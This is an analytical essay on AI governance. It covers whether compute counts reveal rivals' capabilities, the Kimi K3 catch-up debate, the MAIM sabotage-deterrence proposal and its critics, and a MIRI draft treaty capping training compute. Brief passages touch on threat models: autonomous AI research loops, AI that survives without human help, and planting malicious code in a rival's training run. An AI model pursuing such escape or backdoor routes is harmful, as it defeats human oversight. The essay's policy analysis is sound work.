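A developer with few chips might innovate more than its rivals, because it has to economise and can risk an unproven design, since it loses less if the run fails. But testing new methods takes compute, and some of the best methods give larger gains in larger runs. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Junior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The Transformer and the first reasoning model both came from companies with plenty of compute.

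Copying a method is faster than inventing it, but it still takes time. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of the first results from DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. It used about half the compute and scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Even a developer that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Leading developers also copy each other. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

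Distillation is the one remaining route and the only one that clearly favours followers, but its estimated saving is several-fold, less than tenfold. The essay doesn't rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models, and its author calls the evidence limited. Its argument is also about broad ability at the frontier, and a developer that wants one dangerous skill may need much less compute.

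### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, was the most serious challenge to this picture. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding (building what users see on a web page). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it also beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking while costing 40% less. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* summarised a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The Chamber's headline put the gap at a couple of weeks.

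How far K3 trailed American models depended on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) measured how long ago American models had reached K3's level. K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which heavily weights agents and short coding tasks. On Epoch AI's index, K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* noted that this score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39% while some American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

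Projecting the Chinese trend forward gives a longer gap. Scaling01's central estimate was that the trend would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after that model was released to selected users in April 2026.

Computer security provided a more direct test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testing institutes, found that K3 performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models on hacking. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* contrasted that estimate with K3's release ten weeks later, but K3's successes were mostly in other areas.

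K3 is also weak evidence that a developer can catch up without more compute. It has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and probably took far more training compute than K2.5. If the White House is right that Moonshot distilled Fable, some of the computing behind K3 took place on Anthropic's chips. A developer can catch up in narrow skills without more compute, however. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, a skill that could itself save compute.

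### From July to December 2026

Some measures continued to show the gap closing. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, before K3, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3%. These percentages are hard to convert into time because, on tests where every leading model does well, models many months apart can differ by only a few points.

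Frontier models also improved a lot in the same period. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra seven weeks after K3, and it scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, about ten points above K3's preliminary score. A gain of that size takes roughly nine months at the usual pace, though Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index. By November, two newer American models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

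IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that K3 was the best Chinese model in the Arena website's ranking by anonymous votes for 16 to 22 November, at 22nd place. It was only 39 points behind the leader, which means voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. Ordinary users may barely notice a difference that matters a great deal on hard problems.

In late November, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, while American developers tightened their defences against distillation. Moonshot expects its six-month interval between major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The restrictions were also delaying Zhipu's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US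 chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The effects of the two measures are hard to separate because they came at the same time. Still, Moonshot's expected delay is an early sign that followers cannot fully make up for lost chips with better methods.

### What a count of chips can and cannot establish

The record supports using visible compute to estimate the most a rival could have done, much more than to infer what it has done. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their peak speed, these could supply about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take them about two days. In those 90 days, the site's users could have trained one very large model, trained more than forty like K2.5, or trained nothing and served customers.

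The limit covers only the chips an analyst has found. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. A rival that stole a finished model's weights would get around the limit altogether.

The limit also rises as methods improve. If efficiency grows threefold to tenfold a year, then after two years Horinger's present chips could do work that would have taken 730,000 to 8.1 million chips with the old methods. Satellite images would still show the same buildings with 170 MW of capacity.

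## The 2025 sabotage deterrence proposal and whether it would miss such gains

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (March 2025) proposed that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

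A state that threatens sabotage has to notice a dangerous project in time and still be able to disrupt it. Capability gains made on existing chips could prevent it from doing either.

### The logic of the threat

The argument is that if only one state had superintelligence, it might develop cyberattacks and weapons that no rival could withstand, perhaps including ones that neutralised nuclear arsenals. Rivals could not rely on its promise to leave them alone, and they would also suffer if its developers lost control of the system. They would therefore rather disable the project than wait for it to succeed. A state that foresaw this would hold back, because a bid for dominance would probably fail and might start a war.

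Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. A state would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The early steps would show that the state was serious and give its rival a chance to back down. The proposal also calls for talks about red lines, and for building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

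The proposal resembles nuclear deterrence only loosely. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable red line, early warning and near-certain retaliation, and find none of them as secure for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that retaliation is irrelevant. Sabotage would come before the rival finished its project, much like American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme, and the prospect of it could discourage a rival even if nobody could identify the saboteur. This answers the points about retaliation and attribution, but a state that plans to act in advance needs early warning even more than one that plans to retaliate.

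Whether states would behave this way is uncertain. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney splits the prediction into three steps. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these guesses, which one analyst made in December 2025, gives about 25%. The first step assumes that China would see the danger coming. Delaney notes that a large algorithmic breakthrough could take China by surprise, though such a jump would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

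### How far the proposal relies on compute

Hendrycks and colleagues make their strongest claims about watching compute in a chapter on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, rather than in the chapter on deterrence. They call compute the most robust tracker of AI capabilities and expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily. For deterrence, they rely on espionage and on inspections that states would demand under threat of sabotage. Arnold points out that they also mention watching what a developer's scientists do. They expect AI-assisted inspections to help in the far future, when AI development may need less computing power and fewer large sites.

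The 2025 text does not define its suggested red line precisely, but it isn't a number of chips either. The appendix lists three "critical capabilities": highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks soon gave a clearer example in a post on X, quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025): thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which the proposal calls an "intelligence recursion". He expected this to take months and thought that other states would be able to notice and disrupt it.

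Observers could not tell that a state had crossed that line by counting its chips. Running 10,000 copies of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take only about one in every 6,000 of the chips at Colossus 2. A larger model would need more, and the fleet's experiments would need far more, but from outside those experiments would look much like the ones human researchers run today.

Compute matters more to the proposal as a target for sabotage than as something to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can sabotage frontier AI because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. The proposal therefore doesn't rely only on monitoring chips. But spies and inspectors would have to do most of the detecting, and the proposal's confidence about satellites doesn't extend to them.

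### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

In August 2025 Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argued that states would often misjudge each other's progress. Arnold agrees that states should watch compute, chips and data centres, but considers these weak proxies for capability. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much. Arnold's main example is the surprise over DeepSeek-R1. Progress may also come in spurts, so a laboratory could use a breakthrough before its rivals understood what had happened. Intelligence services would have to follow many laboratories, some with several sites.

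More intensive spying could make matters worse. A state that steals a rival's files to check on its progress can also use them to catch up, so the rival has good reason to treat the theft as an attack. The rival may also spread false information to look further behind than it is.

Arnold describes two errors that could follow. In one, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is surging ahead and begins sabotage, when the chips were only for a national cloud-computing service. In the other, American spies miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. Fear of the second error could lead a state to attack early, and a rival that expected this might attack earlier still.

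*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a case in which a state considers firing missiles at a data centre because it mistakenly believes the centre is training the most advanced system so far. The state perhaps makes this mistake because its rival has started to hide its work.

Real projects show how both errors could happen. Colossus 1 suddenly changed users, which could have misled an analyst even with perfect images of the site, and R1's reasoning training was too small to stand out in satellite images. There is less evidence for sudden gains at the frontier, since even R1 was catching up with a model OpenAI had already released.

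Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but argue that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without their proposal. They say states would spy on each other, guess and perhaps attack anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder, regular talks and inspections would make this less chaotic. This is a reasonable argument for preferring the proposal to an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that a state would detect a hidden gain. A rival that expects to go unnoticed has less reason to hold back.

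A small calculation with invented numbers shows how hard it would be to act on such warnings. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival makes a dangerous leap. A state's intelligence service raises the alarm in 30% of the years with a leap and, by mistake, in 10% of the years without one. Then:

chance that an alarm is right = (0.05 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 14%

In 1,000 such years there would be 50 leaps. The service would catch 15 and raise 95 false alarms. The table shows how different kinds of improvement would change this.

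| Intelligence service | Leaps caught, out of 50 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 15 | 95 | 14% |
| Detects 90% of leaps | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Raises false alarms in only 1% of quiet years | 15 | about 10 | 61% |
| Waits until two independent sources agree | about 5 | about 10 | 32% |

Fewer false alarms would make each alarm much more trustworthy, but the service would still miss 35 leaps, or about 45 if it waited for a second source. A year without an alarm would not be very reassuring either, since it would lower the estimated chance of a leap only from 5% to about 4%.

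A state might attack even if the warning was probably wrong. If sabotage always worked, acting on a warning with a 14% chance of being right would make sense whenever losing the race was more than about six times as bad as attacking a harmless project. Leaders who thought their country's survival was at stake could easily believe losing was that much worse. With warnings this poor, a state could miss most real leaps and also start a conflict over one that never happened.

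### Drawing a line that others can see

A threat also has to tell the rival what would trigger it. In MIRI's essay, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, of which the first three concern the red line:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. Other states can monitor the line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.

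Abecassis finds that fully automated AI research makes a poor red line. It comes so late that little time would remain between the crossing and a decisive advantage. A developer can also approach it in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew quickly in 2026, with no single event that a rival could have called a violation. An earlier line, drawn at the abilities that would make automation possible, would be hard to limit to AI research. AI models tend to improve at many things at once, so a model built to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, and a ban on one would also cover the other. Even developers cannot fully predict what post-training will add to a model, and a foreign government would have to judge this from a distance.

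Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. Courts enforce laws that rely on words as vague as "reasonable". Delaney similarly points out that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets or drones would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response. States could clarify their limits through continuing talks and, if those failed, through the first small acts of sabotage.

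These examples show that a threat can deter a rival even when it is vague about where the line is. But a blackout is obvious once it happens, and a country can usually see a foreign jet in its airspace. A laboratory that automates a little more of its research each month may expect nobody outside to notice, which would weaken deterrence.

### Whether the proposal is circular

Abecassis also argues that the proposal assumes states already have the visibility it is supposed to give them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals", so that they don't have to rely on espionage alone. But a state can credibly threaten to punish a violation only if it can detect one, and it wants inspections because it can't yet do so. Abecassis says the state would instead have to threaten things it can already see, such as harmless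 AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival opens its laboratories. This would be an unprecedented form of blackmail, and states would have good reason to resist it.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as developing gradually. Each state would first rely on what it could learn and disrupt on its own, and the fear of sabotage would then give both sides a reason to accept inspections. If a rival refused and fortified its data centres, others could take that as evidence of its intentions.

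This weakens the charge of circularity, because a state could see a refusal and threaten to respond to it even when it could not see progress. But a developer might refuse just to protect its methods. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for that reason, and it would be very unlikely to show more to inspectors from a rival state.

Before any inspections, the arrangement would depend on poor security at AI laboratories. Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that laboratories would need to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and other non-state groups, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories remarkably lax. If that is still true, espionage could reveal gains that satellites cannot, because a stolen research memo may describe a new algorithm in detail. Laboratories need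 better security to protect their models from theft, but it would make the arrangement less stable.

### Time to respond

Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, use the term "breakout time" for the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Rivals must detect the attempt and respond within that time. They might manage this fairly easily if a dangerous capability takes a large pre-training run, but they may get little warning if it takes only a small amount of post-training on an existing model. Once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times could be very short even with limited compute. States might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, which would be difficult to verify.

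Hendrycks and Khoja consider the objection that the loop of automated research could finish in days or weeks. They reply that most projections put the time to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt the loop. Estimates of the loop's speed are too uncertain to rule out either view.

Even several months could be too short. METR spent eleven weeks on site, with Anthropic's help, to estimate the company's pace. A foreign intelligence service would have to learn as much in secret, convince its government and then wait while the government moved up the escalation ladder. Starting with mild sabotage reduces the risk of war, but pausing each time to see how the rival reacts gives it time to finish.

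### What sabotage could still stop

A developer can make an invisible gain on hardware at a known location. If a state's spy reported a breakthrough, that state could attack the developer's data centres even if satellite images had shown nothing unusual. It could also try to cut off the supply of new chips, which Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block for months or years.

Sabotage is much better at preventing a dangerous model from being trained than at stopping the use of one that already exists. Suppose an attack destroyed 99% of the chips at Colossus 2. A training run the size of Grok 4's would then take more than two years instead of about eight days. But the remaining chips could still run about 600,000 copies of a finished model the size of DeepSeek-V3, and the developer could also run a copy of the weights somewhere else.

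Gains from longer running time are the easiest to interrupt, because they last only while the chips keep working. Even so, a few surviving servers might be enough for one important task. In automated research, an attack would do the most damage to the experiments. A better algorithm would survive almost any attack on hardware, since the people who understand it could run it on other chips.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that sabotage deterrence would slow AI progress but not permanently stop it, because better algorithms do not depend on large clusters of chips in particular places. That is overstated, since developers need large clusters to test many algorithms at full scale. Still, efficiency improvements would gradually undo the damage from an attack.

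Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of a developer's chips and its efficiency then grew threefold to tenfold a year, the developer would recover the lost effective compute in about 18 to 39 days. Recovering from a 90% loss would take one to two years at the same rates, and probably longer, because the developer would have fewer chips for research.

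War games suggest the same conclusion, though Abecassis has seen only a few. The players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued at a slower pace. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

Some forms of sabotage could still work against a finished model. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military work. But this would require access to the project before or during training, and a developer that kept a clean earlier copy could go back to it.

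Attackers may also run out of covert methods. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage could continue as each side repaired the weaknesses that earlier attacks exposed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI projects to use AI systems to find and fix flaws in their own software. If cyberattacks stopped working, the threat would depend on missiles, which a state would be far more reluctant to use and which could start a nuclear war.

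Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the American research organisation RAND doubt that a credible threat would change a determined rival's mind. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed. At the invented detection rate of 30%, and if sabotage worked half the time, a secret project would have an 85% chance of avoiding successful sabotage.

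Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even then, because the rival would have to spend money and effort on protection and might choose less provocative methods. It might also choose less visible ones. Delaney observes that if the United States expected sabotage to succeed, its best strategy might be to avoid racing "visibly". A threat aimed at large new data centres would then encourage developers to look for gains that need no new hardware.

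A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay who defended the proposal conceded that AI development might come to need less centralised compute. The commenter argued that states should deliberately keep their projects vulnerable, for example by agreeing to keep their chips in a few large sites and disclose what they use them for. That would preserve hardware as a target, but it would require much of the cooperation that the threats are supposed to produce.

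### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A recent discovery shows how little outsiders might know about an important capability. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The companies had already reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. But they brought forward their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

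Outsiders learned of the discoveries because the government and the companies disclosed them. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say how much compute the work took, so the case is not evidence that such a capability needs little compute. But no satellite image could have shown what mathematics the models were working on. A foreign intelligence service may have found out earlier by other means.

The companies withheld much of what a rival government would want to know. They did not name any affected algorithm or publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, but a joint statement it issued the same day with two other federal bodies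 said there was no immediate and widespread threat. A rival trying to decide whether the United States had crossed a red line on cyberattack would have had to choose between these descriptions or rely on its spies.

Sabotage would also have come too late, because destroying the data centre where a model found a mathematical weakness does not remove the knowledge once researchers have written it down. However, the discoveries may not have given one state a lasting monopoly. Two companies made such discoveries separately, and the companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do AI research.

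### Resilience and earlier red lines

Some of the RAND critics have since proposed making societies and AI projects harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient to discourage conflict over AI and avoid disruption to American progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

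Resilience has an advantage when a rival's progress is hard to see, because a state can replace weak encryption or protect its power grid without knowing how far the rival has come. A false alarm would cost the state money rather than start a war. But a more resilient AI industry would be harder to sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening AI projects could look like a drastic escalation. Resilience would also help much less if the first superintelligence gave its owner an overwhelming advantage.

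The disagreement remains unresolved. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) still referred readers to the original proposal, Abecassis's essay and the RAND critique for different views. Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line to something easier to see, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. States could then act before anyone had a model worth hiding, but they would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI for a time.

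## A proposed treaty that caps training and restricts research

A legal limit on training compute would give states something definite to check, but the limit would weaken every year as methods improved. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that tries to solve this problem by restricting AI research as well as training. They work at MIRI, and two of them, Abecassis and Barnett, have also criticized sabotage deterrence.

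The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead it, each with a veto, and a technical body would run it from day to day. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a similar moratorium two years earlier.

### Three limits on training

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their proposed treaty limits training FLOP instead.

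| Limit | What it covers | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Banned |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of a finished model, including any model older than the treaty | Banned |
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance |

The proposed treaty's highest limit on training is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin for better methods.

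The post-training limit deals with powerful models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall the released weights, but it could limit how much people improve them.

Oversight would start at 10^22 FLOP. Above that level, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could also learn from tests of the resulting models whether a given amount of compute was producing more capability than before.

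To back up these rules, the treaty would require anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s to keep them in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

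These limits would still leave room for a gain like DeepSeek-R1's. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during its reinforcement learning, and writing a token and then training on it takes roughly 8 FLOP per active weight. If every answer had run to the maximum length, the total would have been:

2.1 × 10^11 tokens × 37 billion weights × 8 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

That is below the post-training ceiling. At a more realistic 6,000 tokens per answer, the total is about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the level at which oversight starts. The 512 chips would have been in a declared facility, so inspectors might have noticed the work anyway. They could not have noticed the training of the best of the distilled students, which would take eight chips about nine days.

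The draft also applies its limits to each run separately and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could therefore split a large post-training project into several smaller ones, unless inspectors refused to approve them.

### Why the treaty restricts research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it. Steady improvements in algorithms would let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less and less compute. A sudden advance on the scale of the Transformer could do the same with little warning. Methods unlike today's neural networks might need far less compute from the start.

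A limit on hardware can't prevent such discoveries, since researchers can test some new designs on a handful of old chips. The treaty would therefore restrict work on making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on designing more efficient AI chips and on spreading a training run over many small sites, because both would make secret projects harder to detect. The technical body would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. States would monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

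The list of approved techniques would help enforce these rules. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a declared training run, it would be evidence of forbidden research.

### How fast a ceiling loses force

Suppose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP takes effect and efficiency keeps improving. The time until 10^24 FLOP achieves what 10^26 achieved at the start is:

years = ln(10^26 ÷ 10^24) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

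At a threefold yearly gain, this is ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years. The table applies the formula to other rates and shows how the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would weaken over time.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 | Chips that 16 H100s could replace after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 7.2 | 58 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 144 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1,600 |
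| 60 times | 1.1 | 58,000 |

The ceiling would have to fall a hundredfold over the same period, to 10^22 FLOP, to remain as restrictive as it was originally. Sixteen unmonitored H100s can do that much computation in a week. The technical body's director could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to it. Lower limits would also force inspectors to look for ever smaller clusters. If training efficiency rose tenfold each year, then after about three and a half years a single H100 running for a year could match an original 10^26 FLOP run.

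The treaty would probably slow this erosion even if its research rules failed. Much of the historical gain came from methods that work better in larger training runs, and the treaty would stop runs from growing. But models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more already exist, so developers would be catching up, and catch-up gains tend to be faster than gains at the frontier.

Delaying the treaty has a similar effect to failing to restrict research. Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in November 2025. If training efficiency has since increased three- to tenfold a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP can now achieve what took between 3 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP then.

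### The European Union's threshold

The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold for a more modest purpose. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP normally has extra duties to assess and reduce risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

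The European compute count covers several of the less visible routes, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For V3 that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, some 17 times the upper estimate for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

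Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and European governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated law of 27 July still had the original figure.

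It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, which could overwhelm regulators. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to identify the most advanced models of the day. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, as the treaty would, if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger.

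The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made a broader criticism of fixed thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that thresholds ignore what people do with a model after training. Supporters of compute regulation had already accepted part of this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expected hardware and software progress to erode many such rules, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) called thresholds one tool among many and suggested studying effective compute as an alternative measure. R1 and o3 later bore out much of Hooker's criticism, although the most capable models still come from developers with a lot of compute.

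Counting inference compute along with training compute would not easily fix a compute threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the total would then depend on both how the developer made the model and how each customer uses it.

Europe's other powers may matter more than the number. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The law may also cover models that a company never releases, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

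### What could end governments' ability to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (August 2026) lists 15 developments that would make a regime like the MIRI treaty impossible and rates how hard each would be to undo. Four are reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections and a lack of credible enforcement. Six are difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips. Five are "almost impossible" to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new paradigms (including inference scaling), the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of AI that can survive without human help.

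Barnett doesn't argue separately for the rating of algorithmic progress, but there is a good case for it. Inspectors can collect and count chips, whereas a method survives in papers, code and the memories of everyone who has used it. Even a successful research ban would only stop further progress, not raise compute requirements back to what they were in an earlier year.

A dangerous model would be similarly hard to take back. Its weights might fit in about a terabyte, and training normally creates many copies on different machines. According to Barnett, no one yet knows how to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted. A small cluster could run a model that had taken 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, so governments would have to monitor far more hardware.

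Barnett also argues that nobody would recognise the point of no return in advance, and recommends acting early. Barnett mostly proposes preparations short of a halt: tracking chips, keeping chip production in a few places, developing ways to monitor chips' workloads, requiring developers to report capabilities, and building diplomatic contacts.

### What else inspectors could watch

Because counting compute misses so much, the treaty relies on several other sources of evidence.

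| Source | Gains it could reveal | Intrusiveness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and their work | New algorithms, training data and reinforcement learning methods | High for the people involved | Precedents in nuclear policy, untried for AI |
| Inference workloads | Long runs, automated research, distillation from a monitored model | High for users and companies | Works with cooperative companies, not against hostile states |
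| Tests of declared models | The combined effect of all improvements | Moderate | In regular use, but incomplete |
| Whistleblowers | Any of them, if someone knows and speaks | Low for most people, dangerous for the informant | Established in some countries' laws |

Researchers are the best source on new algorithms. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 named contributors across six leading models, then raised their estimate to about 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. They think only a few hundred of these people are critical to frontier development. Under the treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track changes in their employment and place auditors in some organisations. An international centre founded in 1994 did something comparable with former Soviet weapons scientists to keep them in peaceful jobs.

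This would work best against large projects. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could explore an unconventional approach unnoticed. Interviews would also reveal less if AI systems did most of the research, and Barnett says restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective.

Monitoring inference would help with that case. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how people run models and found that 15 already had a basis in commercial technology. None was adequate against a state running its own models. Companies can watch their customers' requests, but a government could give false information about which model it was running. Checking individual requests would also expose private conversations and business secrets.

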